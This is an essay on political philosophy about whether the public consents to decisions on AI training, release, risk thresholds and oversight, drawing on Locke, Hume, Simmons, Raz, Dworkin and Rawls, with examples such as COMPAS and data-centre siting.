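# Public consent to AI oversight and deployment decisions, and the role of persuasion

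## The decisions at issue and what public consent means

Public consent to a decision about artificial intelligence is permission that the people affected give to whoever makes the decision. Political philosophers have argued for centuries over when some people may hold power over others. That question now applies to AI, because a few companies, agencies and courts decide which AI systems exist, who may use them and who checks them, mostly without asking the people affected. Some of the people making these decisions acknowledge this. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Fortune (2025) reported. He told CBS News he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

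How much should follow from that admission depends on which decision is at issue.

### Six decisions

The earliest decision is whether to train a stronger model. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve security and alignment, which is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if progress by January falls short. Amodei argued that losing six weeks matters in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay may well have been wise,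 but Anthropic set the standard, judged that it fell short, and will decide for itself when to resume. Its decision affects everyone exposed to the finished model, as well as people who would have gained from having it sooner.

Another decision is whether to release a model. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended targets and without a human directing each step. That met the threshold for "Critical", the higher of two danger levels on OpenAI's scale, and called for stronger safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.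 The US government was involved in some releases during 2026, but the framework leaves the final decision to the company. The consequences reach anyone who runs or relies on software with a security flaw, including people who aren't OpenAI customers.

Someone also has to set the risk level at which release stops. OpenAI changed its limit in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Under the new policy, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains these limits, again as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier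 RL Training*.

Anthropic has also changed its policy. The first version, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but it concerns how much risk other people should run, and Anthropic itself both made and accepted it.

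Companies also choose their own outside examiners, though the public bears the harm if those examiners miss something. Before deploying Astra, OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up, has been able to approve the selection, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

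Public authorities use AI directly on people, and the philosopher Seth Lazar lists welfare, healthcare and pre-trial detention among the uses. His example is COMPAS, a secret program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts use the score when deciding whom to hold before trial. A judge makes the decision, but Northpointe, the firm that owns the program, designed the score. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that Northpointe's chief executive could shift outcomes in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to favour one idea of fairness over another. The defendant bears the result and cannot move the case to a court that does not use the software. A prisoner before a parole board that relied on such a score, or a claimant at a welfare office, would be in much the same position.

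Finally, someone has to decide where to build data centres, the warehouses of machines on which AI models train and run. If a company asks a town council to rezone farmland for one, the council usually decides, often alongside the electricity utility and a regulator. The neighbours get the noise, the power lines and the tax revenue, while most of the people who use the models live elsewhere. The residents elect the council and can vote it out, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has that power over the people who decide whether to release a model.

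Deployment decisions are choices to release an AI system or to use it on or among people, such as releasing Astra or scoring defendants. Oversight decisions, such as setting a risk limit or picking testers, settle who tests, monitors or can stop a system, and by what rules. Decisions about training runs and data centres come earlier and don't fit neatly into either category, but they determine what there will be to deploy and oversee.

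### What legitimacy is

Power is legitimate when its holder is entitled to exercise it, whether or not the holder uses it well. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) frames the problem of legitimacy as why anyone may hold power over anyone else among free and equal people.

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in another sense, and mixing the two causes a good deal of confusion. For Weber, a regime was legitimate if the people under it believed in it, whether from respect for tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. This belief mattered to him because he thought it produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). But a belief that power is rightful can be false, so Weber's sense is better called perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt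 point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron were all thought to be upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated decisions, because people stop questioning what they use every day, a computed score looks objective, and the workings are often a trade secret.

The political theorist David Beetham corrected Weber by arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, rather than when people believe it is legitimate. If Beetham is right, "do you trust OpenAI to decide?" is the wrong poll question. Pollsters should ask people what would entitle a company to decide, and someone should then check whether OpenAI meets those conditions.

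Acceptance requires even less than belief. People accept something when they say or show that they will go along with it, and they may do so even if they consider it an outrage, because they have no way out. A defendant scored by COMPAS, for example, has to go along with the score. Acceptability is whether something deserves to be accepted, which depends on reasons rather than on how many people accept it. Researchers disagree about how much acceptance proves, but it cannot by itself show that anyone was entitled to decide.

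Good results do not show public consent either, though this claim faces stronger opposition. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a brilliant investor whose friend wastes money. The investor would manage the friend's finances honestly and better than the friend does, but still has no right to take them over. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City*, makes the point with a real institution, the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions. He finds the Board's rulings often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but thinks it lacks the authority to govern because it owes its existence to Facebook's say-so.

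The legal philosopher Joseph Raz takes an opposing view, that authority is justified if people act on their own reasons better by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. On this view, a laboratory could earn authority by knowing best. This is somewhat plausible when everyone shares the goal and only the means are technical, but much less so when people disagree about the goal. Expertise in building models does not settle, for instance, how much risk of catastrophe is worth running for faster medical research. Lazar grants that a good enough end might excuse unaccountable power in a grave emergency, though he thinks such emergencies should be rare. The excuse would override people's objection without answering it.

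Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that work on AI governance focuses on avoiding bad effects and risks overlooking procedure. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, but someone persuaded by Raz would want an argument for that.

### Three questions about power

Lazar's way of keeping these matters apart is to ask of any power who holds it, how they use it and for what ends. The questions are independent, and a good answer to one does not supply the others. (His labels differ from the usual ones. He keeps "legitimacy" for the "how" and calls the "who" a question of authority, while noting that most political philosophers call that legitimacy, which is the sense defined above.)

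With Astra, OpenAI has worked hardest on the question "For what ends?", which here means whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough for the benefits to be worth having. "How?" is about procedure. Lazar wants power confined to a defined sphere, exercised under clear rules that people know in advance and that treat like cases alike, and open to challenge by those it affects. OpenAI's published thresholds partly meet this standard, but rewriting them as the models reach them partly undoes this, and the framework gives outsiders who think the company has judged wrongly no way to appeal. The answer to "Who?" is OpenAI's leadership, and the framework explains how they decide but not why the decision is theirs.

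Consent answers the "who" question because it can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Taking a neighbour's car is theft unless the neighbour, who has the right to decide who uses it, has agreed to lend it. John Locke built a theory of government on this principle in 1690, holding that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Consent does not answer the other questions. Someone who borrows a car with permission can still drive it badly or use it in a bank robbery, and in Locke's theory a government that overrides natural law loses its legitimacy even if people once consented to it.

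For many products, a company needs no fresh consent, because elected legislatures wrote the laws under which it does business. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this for insurers who set premiums and employers who hire, since the state has already authorised those powers. They are concerned with new relations of power, where the parties or the kind of power have changed. COMPAS, for example, gave part of a judge's influence to a software firm that no legislature had put in that position. A frontier release may or may not create a new power in this sense, depending on the case. The argument that it does is much stronger for a system whose own maker rates it able to break into well-defended networks than for a chatbot that drafts letters.

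### Consent, authorisation, persuasion, manipulation

Informed consent is permission that someone gives voluntarily after being told the relevant information and understanding it. It is voluntary when the person has a reasonable alternative to saying yes. People often substitute two weaker forms of consent. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct, such as staying in a country or using a product. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions, whether or not they ever gave it.

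Members of a public seldom all consent individually, so democracies use a collective substitute called democratic authorisation, which grants power through a procedure in which the people governed have equal influence. A major difference from consent is that it binds the outvoted. Citizens must obey a law even if they voted against it, whereas a patient can refuse an operation. Lazar identifies three similarities between authorisation and consent. People must know what they are authorising for the authorisation to be effective, they must be able to withdraw it, and it must be public. To illustrate the need for publicity, he imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. When the constables start giving orders the next morning, the town has failed to give them authority because none of them can show a right to it.

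Persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving them reasons or evidence they can weigh, while manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A company arguing for a release is persuading if it publishes its test results, including the bad ones, but manipulating if it hides a failed test or exploits a fear it knows is groundless. A speaker who stands to gain is not necessarily manipulating. Some in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates AI's dangers to help Anthropic's business, which he denies. People can test this charge by checking whether his claims are true and whether he leaves out evidence against them.

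Manipulation invalidates consent because a deceived person has agreed to something other than what will happen. Honest persuasion leaves consent possible but is not itself consent. For example, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development should slow down without stopping, and sets out what laws should govern it. A reader who is convinced on every point has formed an opinion about Anthropic's plans but has not given Anthropic permission to carry them out.

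### The steps

Anyone seeking the public's consent to one of these decisions, or judging a claim that the public has consented, needs to go through the following steps in order.

1. Name the decision: who would do what, and who would bear the result.
2. Choose the standard it must meet, whether each person's consent, democratic authorisation or expert judgement under a mandate.
3. Tell people what matters, and find out whether they have understood it.
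4. Keep persuasion within limits, so that it does not turn into manipulation.
5. Measure acceptance, without taking it for permission.
6. Obtain permission that binds the decision-maker, including when the answer is no.
7. Keep that permission revocable, with someone able to withdraw it in time to matter.

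## When consent is the right standard, and when it cannot be had

The most demanding standard for a decision about AI is the consent of everyone it affects. Surgeons meet a similar standard when they get a patient's consent before operating. If OpenAI could meet it before releasing Astra, few people could question the company's right to go ahead. Philosophers arguing about kings explained centuries ago why rulers almost never meet this standard, and most of their reasons also apply to AI companies.

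### Locke, Hume and the sleeping passenger

Locke argues in his *Second Treatise of Government* that once people have consented to form a society, the majority decides for everyone. He sees no alternative, because illness, business and disagreement make it "next to impossible" to get every individual to agree to every decision. In his view, the majority may overrule the minority, but only because the minority agreed to join the society.

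Hardly anyone formally joins a country, though, so Locke argued that everyone else gives tacit consent. He thought anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or just travels on its highways has consented to obey its laws.

Locke's tacit consent would give a chatbot company very little, even if it has a hundred million users and using an app is a bit like travelling on a highway. The duty to obey lasts only while a person is using the land or the road. It doesn't make the traveller a member of the society, any more than a long stay in someone's house makes a guest one of the family. Parents also can't consent on behalf of their children. Applied to a chatbot, tacit consent would oblige users to follow the provider's rules only while they used it, and would oblige nobody else.

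David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), thought even this was too generous. He called the people's consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but he found almost no government that had it. Nearly all had begun in conquest or usurpation. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, which its admirers treated as a nation choosing its own ruler, a majority of some seven hundred people had decided for nearly ten million. Hume was sure that most of the ten million were happy with the result, but they had been given no choice, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit.

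Hume had two objections to inferring consent from residence. First, people can consent by staying only if they believe their allegiance is up to them, and most people think they owe it simply because of where they were born. Second, many people can't just leave, such as a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and would drown if he left it. It would be absurd to say that this man freely accepts the captain's authority by staying.

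Hume's best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler, government and laws. A clinic that buys an AI diagnostic tool after comparing several and considering doing without one is in much the same position. A warehouse worker whose employer installs software to track how fast everyone works is closer to Hume's example of a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

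Most people who dislike a new technology would face something milder than drowning if they refused it. Hume's example shows that staying is sometimes no evidence of consent, but it doesn't show how bad the alternative has to be for that to be true.

### What counts as saying yes

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act in an area where normally only you are free to act, and taking on a duty not to interfere. On his account, you must consent intentionally and express it in some way.

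Silence can express it. Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. All the members have now consented, and all of them have to turn up on Tuesday. But silence counts as consent only under certain conditions:

1. People know that someone is asking for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable time in which to object, and they know how to do it.
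3. They know when that time runs out.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not cost them dearly.

If a chairman accepted objections only from members who could do a back handspring or were willing to cut off an arm, nobody could take the members' silence as consent.

Living in a country fails this test for nearly everyone, because no official ever puts the choice to them. Simmons also considered a state that did offer the choice. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates says that Athens let each young man look over its laws and, if he disliked them, take his property and leave. The political theorist Joseph Tussman believed that a formal choice like this would turn residence into real consent, even if the alternative were unpleasant. Simmons doubted this, because even if a state paid for poor people to emigrate, they would have to leave behind their home, family and friends, which most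 people value above everything else. He concluded that only a small minority of citizens in most modern states have consented to their governments.

Simmons argues that so many people have thought otherwise because they confuse consent with two other things. The first is approval, which is an attitude. Someone can approve of a government for a lifetime without agreeing to anything, or agree to something while hating it. The second is doing something that creates a similar duty. A man who joins a game of baseball has to accept the umpire's decisions, but that may be because it would be unfair to play and then ignore them, even if he never gave the umpire permission.

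### Does using AI mean consenting to it?

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its launch. This shows that millions of people tried the product and many found it worth keeping, though people sometimes treat such figures as proof that the public has agreed to what AI companies are doing. Someone who reads the terms of service and opens an account has also consented to those terms. New users have to agree to the terms to sign up, and a person who only wanted help with a recipe can close the page and lose almost nothing.

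Agreeing to a company's terms of service does not mean agreeing to everything else the company does. When OpenAI loosened its release policy in April 2025, people who kept using ChatGPT were not consenting to the change, because nobody had asked them about it or given them a deadline to object. They could cancel their accounts, but the company would have had trouble telling whether they were protesting or had lost interest.

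A looser definition of consent doesn't help much either. Raz thought Simmons was wrong to require an intention to take on a duty. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives his example of a park with a notice requiring everyone who enters to follow certain rules. People enter to enjoy the park, not to take on duties. For Raz, consent requires only that they believe their behaviour will change what others are entitled or obliged to do, that it will do so because they have this belief, and that onlookers will understand it that way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may well have consented to the terms of service. But almost nobody who does so believes that it entitles the chatbot's maker to build a more powerful one.

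Another reply is that many users know little about the drawbacks and risks of these systems, so their use can't amount to informed consent. A further reply is that others use AI because they fear falling behind colleagues who do. This second point is easy to overstate, since many useful tools put pressure on people who don't have them, and few would say that accountants didn't consent to using spreadsheets. How much the pressure undermines consent depends on what the user would lose by refusing. A freelance translator who would lose most of her clients has much less choice than someone who uses AI to make birthday cards, yet the company's figures count each of them as one user.

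Even a well-informed user under no pressure has consented only to the product they are using, not to the developer's other projects. Someone may love a translation app and be horrified by its developer's attempt to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Companies rarely ask the public before selling something, so this objection would apply to almost every product. It is stronger when a product endangers people who didn't buy it. If criminals used a model like Astra to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would suffer whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT, and they wouldn't have consented to that risk just because other people subscribed.

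A defender of the companies could argue from fairness that people who enjoy the benefits of AI should accept some of its burdens. This might give a heavy user a reason to put up with a data centre down the road. But as with the baseball player, the duty would arise without consent, and it would not extend to people who get no benefit.

### Agreement that people would have given

If people haven't agreed to something, perhaps it is enough that they would have. John Rawls built the best-known modern theory of justice on this idea. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Since none of them can tell who will end up rich or poor, they can't choose principles that favour themselves. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the choosers know who they are, but they are looking for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.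 Stark (2000) points out in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* that both philosophers build moral ideas into the set-up. Scanlon, for instance, gives his choosers a moral motive and rules out coercion.

Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in *The Original Position* (1973), where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weak kind of contract. Suppose two people are playing poker and find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he has winning cards. The first player may well be right to say "You would have agreed to this if I'd brought it up before we started", but he is only saying that the proposal is fair. If it is fair, the other player should accept it for that reason, and the agreement he never made gives him no further reason to.

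What a person would have agreed to is sometimes plainly irrelevant. Dworkin imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, many writers and artists might have let a company train AI on their work for free in 2015, before anyone knew what it would be worth, but that gives no company a right to it today.

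Dworkin allows one kind of exception. When a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters a great deal whether the man would agree to a transfusion, because the doctor can't ask him and the answer shows what he wants at the time. The public can be asked, but companies sometimes talk as if it couldn't be, suggesting that anyone who understood what a new model could do for medicine would want it released.

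Rawls anticipated the question of why an imaginary agreement should interest anyone. He answered, in a passage Dworkin quotes, that we already accept the conditions built into the imaginary choice, or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to. For example, we think people shouldn't get to design the rules around their own advantages. The thought experiment helps us work out what follows from beliefs we already hold, which is valuable but doesn't involve anyone giving permission.

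Stark thinks that Dworkin's objection does not apply to a large class of theories. Most moral rules, such as the rule against needlessly harming others, bind people whether or not they have consented to them. So when Scanlon uses hypothetical agreement to explain why a moral rule is binding, the lack of actual agreement is no objection. Stark also defends political theories of hypothetical consent, though that defence depends on a particular view of how legitimacy relates to the duty to obey.

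For AI, Dworkin and Stark can both be right. If nobody could reasonably reject a rule against releasing a powerful hacking tool without strong safeguards, the rule applies to every AI company, including those that object. But someone still has to decide whether Astra's safeguards are strong enough, and imagining what reasonable people would choose doesn't show that OpenAI should be the one to decide. The philosopher Jean Hampton worried that hypothetical consent leads to a "Platonic conception of political authority", after Plato's proposal that philosophers should be kings. If all that matters is what reasonable people would accept, the wise can work that out without consulting anyone else.

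Hypothetical consent is a better reason to reject a proposal than to approve one. If nobody would accept a release if they didn't know whether they would be a shareholder or a patient in the hospital, that is a strong reason not to go ahead. If everybody would accept it, the company has a good argument to present to the people who can give permission.

### One person at a time

Much of the AI that governments and companies use makes decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or where a child goes to school. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent usually fails in these cases, although having a particular person to ask makes it look more promising.

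People often can't tell when an automated system is making a decision about them, and they can't consent to something they don't know about. Better disclosure would partly fix this. But a model may combine millions of features that all affect one another, and a simple explanation will leave a lot out. People would also need to know what data went into the system, how the office uses its output, and how all this is likely to affect them. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some of the public will never understand enough to give meaningful consent, however good the explanations become.

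Stone and Mittelstadt regard the lack of alternatives as more serious. A defendant scored by COMPAS has none. If every lender uses automated scoring, a borrower can't avoid it. A public school that doesn't use an algorithm for admissions may be too far away for a family. Poor and marginalised people generally have the fewest alternatives, so if the legitimacy of these systems depended on consent, those people would be the most likely to be subject to illegitimate ones. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes automated decisions, where a person can reasonably go without what is on offer.

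High stakes alone don't seem to rule out consent, since few decisions have higher stakes than surgery, and surgery is the standard example of something that requires it. Consent depends on whether a person who says no still has a tolerable option, and when the stakes are high they often don't. Sometimes the organisation using the AI can provide one. A hospital that wants software to read its patients' scans can offer a human reading to anyone who prefers it, with no extra charge and no long wait. A patient who then picks the software has really chosen it. If the hospital instead sends everyone who declines to the back of a six-month queue, it makes refusing too hard for acceptance to count as consent, much as Simmons's chairman does by asking for back handsprings.

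Governments often can't offer an alternative, or won't. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, point out that Locke's tacit consent relied on people being able to leave. They can't when the state runs tax filing, identity checks and welfare payments through AI. Chung and Schiff went on to compare the use of AI in government with five theories of the social contract, and found that it falls short of all of them:

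| Theorist | How people consent | Where AI causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | They authorise a ruler once, and go on obeying | The systems keep changing, with no new agreement; welfare claimants obey because they need the money |
| Locke | They join expressly, or tacitly by using what the state provides | They can't do without the services, so they can't leave |
| Rousseau | They take part in making the laws | Technical staff write rules into software that citizens never see |
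| Rawls | They would choose the arrangement from an impartial position | Hidden bias produces results that nobody in that position would accept |
| Nozick | They make actual, voluntary agreements | Companies build profiles of people who never dealt with them |

This account is useful but needs some care. Chung and Schiff say Rousseau rejects tacit consent, but Simmons quotes him as writing that once a state exists, "residence constitutes consent". More importantly, much of ordinary government would also fail these tests. Citizens don't personally write food safety rules, and they can't opt out of them. Rousseau and Nozick set such high standards that failing to meet them doesn't show that AI is unusual. The point about Locke is stronger, because it identifies a problem that gets worse as more services move to AI.

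Where people can't opt out, Chung and Schiff recommend safeguards that come as close as possible to the conditions for consent. For instance, citizens would have time to review and challenge a new rule before a tax agency's AI system applies it. This would be an improvement, but it isn't the "opt-in" window Chung and Schiff call it, because a taxpayer who challenges the rule and loses still has to pay.

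### Ten thousand people and one refusal

Other decisions affect thousands of people, and nobody can list everyone affected. In *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger saw engineering as a kind of experiment on society and thought it should require informed consent, as medical experiments do. They proposed consent by proxy for cases where engineers can't identify the individuals affected. Van de Poel (2015) reports their two conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. The information that a rational person would need must be widely published in understandable form, and a group must consent on behalf of many people who share its interests, concerns and exposure to the risk.

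Van de Poel doubts that either condition works for new technology. The information may not exist, because some of the risks are unknown until people start using the technology. In medicine, doctors usually know what could go wrong, even if they are unsure how likely it is. The second condition leaves open whether the whole group has to agree. If it does, one member can block everything. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members and the people they speak for haven't consented.

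The central objection to requiring informed consent, which Van de Poel credits to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is that it gives every affected person a veto, however much everyone else stands to gain. This causes few problems in medicine, because a patient who refuses a drug doesn't stop others from taking it. Some technologies also allow individual choice. For example, anyone worried about nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy another brand. But people living near a nuclear reactor can't individually opt out of the risk of a meltdown, so one person's refusal must either stop the reactor for everyone or have no effect.

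Unanimity is hard to get in a large group. Suppose a decision affects 10,000 people, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of refusing. The chance that they all agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. On average ten people will refuse, and a requirement of unanimity would block the decision despite 99.9% support. For an even chance of unanimity, either the group could have no more than about 690 members with the same refusal rate, or each of the 10,000 people's chance of refusing would have to fall to about 1 in 14,000.

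Real people talk to each other and share the same worries, so their decisions aren't independent and their refusals tend to cluster. This makes complete agreement somewhat more likely than calculated, and mass refusal more likely too. But the calculation leaves out people who would be willing to agree but say no in the hope of being paid to change their minds, which is tempting when they have a veto.

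The same arithmetic shows a weakness in proxy consent. If twelve people picked at random from the 10,000 decide for everyone, they will all consent almost 99 times in 100. Unanimity is easier to reach mainly because the committee usually leaves out the ten or so people who would have refused, and those people will still bear the risk.

Defenders of collective consent answer the veto objection by arguing that a veto is sometimes right even in a group decision, for example when the plan threatens someone's life or health. It would be wrong, however, to give one to a landowner who has no use for land that other people need to survive. When a veto would give one person too much power, each person's say should depend on how much they have at stake.

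This idea is attractive, and it explains why people living beside a proposed data centre seem to deserve more of a say than people on the other side of town, but it is harder to put into practice. Suppose a town has 3,100 voters. All 100 who live next to the site oppose the data centre, and the other 3,000 split 1,800 to 1,200 in favour. With equal votes, the data centre wins by 1,800 to 1,300. If each neighbour's vote counts five times, it still wins, by 1,800 to 1,700. If each counts ten times, it loses by 2,200 to 1,800. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides the result, and the town would need a fair way to choose that person. Weighted voting may be a good way to make some decisions, but it is more an alternative to democratic authorisation than a form of consent, because the losers still have to live with a result they voted against.

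The request for consent also comes late. By the time the town votes, the company has picked the site, the size and the power supply. Residents can only say yes or no, though they might have preferred a smaller building, or the same one two miles away.

### When to ask each person

Consent is the right standard when a decision affects something a person has the right to control, such as their body, home, liberty or private information. This follows from Simmons's definition, and it is narrower than requiring consent from everyone the decision affects. A bookshop loses customers when a rival opens across the street, but the rival doesn't need the bookshop's permission to open.

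Even then, asking each person makes sense only if the decision-maker can find and ask the people concerned and can leave out anyone who refuses without changing the decision for the rest, and if those who refuse still have a reasonable alternative. If all three conditions hold, the decision-maker should ask everyone individually and respect each refusal, even if most people said yes in a survey. If only the alternative is missing, the decision-maker should try to provide one before claiming that anybody consented.

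A hospital that wants AI to read scans can meet these conditions, and so can a company that wants to train its next model on its users' conversations. But a court that needed defendants' consent could hardly detain anyone, so its right to use COMPAS has to come from the law rather than a signed consent form. Many decisions have some parts that need individual consent and others that can't depend on it. A company building a data centre needs the consent of the farmer whose land it wants to buy, but it can't limit the noise to neighbours who agreed to it.

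The decision to release Astra has to be split in the same way. OpenAI can ask each customer what it may do with their data. It can't exempt a hospital patient from the danger of criminals using the model, so individual consent is impossible for that part of the decision. The company still needs permission, but from a body with the right to decide for people who disagree. OpenAI's users are not such a body, even if nearly all of them are in favour, because in Locke's scheme a majority can decide for the rest only after everyone has agreed to join, and the patient has not agreed.

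## When experts may decide, and who must authorise them

If nobody can ask every hospital patient about Astra, someone has to decide for them. The obvious candidates are the people who understand the model best, most of whom work for OpenAI and a few for government agencies and independent safety organisations. People already let experts make many decisions. Engineers, for example, decide how much steel goes into a bridge, and few drivers would feel safer if the public voted on it.

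### The case for letting experts decide

Joseph Raz made the strongest case for expert rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought an authority's orders should rest on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Parents, for instance, have a reason not to give a child a drug that damages the liver, whether or not an agency has banned it. The agency has authority over a parent if she would probably follow such reasons better by obeying it than by judging for herself. Its order then replaces her own reasoning about the drug instead of adding one more reason for her to weigh.

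This may sound servile, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose the agency is right about whether a drug is safe 90% of the time, and the parent is right 70% of the time. If she obeys only when she agrees, she acts on her own judgement every time and is right 70% of the time. To gain from the agency's knowledge she has to obey it even when she thinks it is wrong. (She could do better still if she could tell when the agency was likely to slip up, but most parents can't.)

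On this view, authority varies with the person and the subject. The agency may have none over a pharmacologist who knows more about the drug than it does.

Raz's argument supports expert regulators better than it supports AI companies. OpenAI's engineers may know more than anyone about whether Astra's safeguards will work, but the company wants to sell Astra and stay ahead of its rivals, and those aims give patients no reason to take a risk. An agency with equally good engineers and nothing to sell would be more likely to act on the patients' reasons. It might even have authority over OpenAI, whose managers don't want a disaster but could misjudge the danger when a competitor is about to overtake them.

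Expert rule is most tempting in an emergency. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to deal with the threat. A pandemic might meet all three conditions. Advanced AI may be dangerous enough, and legislatures may be too slow, but the evidence about what to do is far from robust. Informed people still disagree about whether a careful company makes the world safer by stopping AI development or by continuing to compete.

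### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows best has the right to give orders. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine an investor who knows exactly what her friend should do with his savings but has no right to touch them.

Raz replied that knowledge might still be necessary for political authority, since such objections show only that it isn't sufficient. That is fair, but a company that relied on this reply would need something besides knowledge to justify its power. Peter also doubts that there is always enough knowledge to settle a political question. Ten equally good engineers could agree that releasing Astra carries a 1% chance of a hospital network shutting down within a year, but split five to five over whether to release it.

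In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult scores from COMPAS, a program that assesses defendants' risk of reoffending, when sentencing, but required warnings about the program's secrecy and limitations. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes the ruling to mean that COMPAS may inform a sentence but not determine it. Judges can keep to that distinction because they can reach a view without the program. COMPAS also has little claim to be an expert, since researchers found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each defendant.

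Good ends can sometimes justify using power that nobody granted. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, which had no right to rule but was justified in enforcing its law against murder. Similarly, OpenAI's engineers could justifiably shut down a model that had started attacking hospitals, without asking anyone first. That wouldn't give them a standing right to decide which models everyone else has to live with.

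Some defenders of democracy argue that voters are more likely than experts to find the right answer. They often rely on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and each voter independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, a majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which they don't if they have all read the same alarming article. Hélène Landemore argues instead that people who think differently from one another can outperform a group of similar experts.

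The theorist Cristina Lafont objects that these arguments treat citizens only as sources of information. Once somebody had found the correct answer, everyone else would have to defer, and the arguments would no longer support letting them vote. If voters have a right to decide, it can't depend on their making better decisions than the experts.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls wanted to justify political power to people who disagree about religion and morality. He held that such power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He thought officials should defend those essentials with public reasons, which draw on common sense, uncontroversial science and shared values such as free speech and equal political rights. In his view, officials shouldn't rely on a doctrine that only some citizens believe.

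Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms in 2018. He argued that when the people who run a system disagree with the people subject to its decisions, public reasons give them common ground. A welfare office would fail this test if its software marked down unmarried couples because the director thought they were living in sin. The office could still require proof of income, because even an applicant who resents the requirement can see the reason for it.

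Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reasons can settle the more detailed choices. Rawls applied public reasons to fundamental questions, which he expected them to answer, and he thought most political questions were not fundamental.

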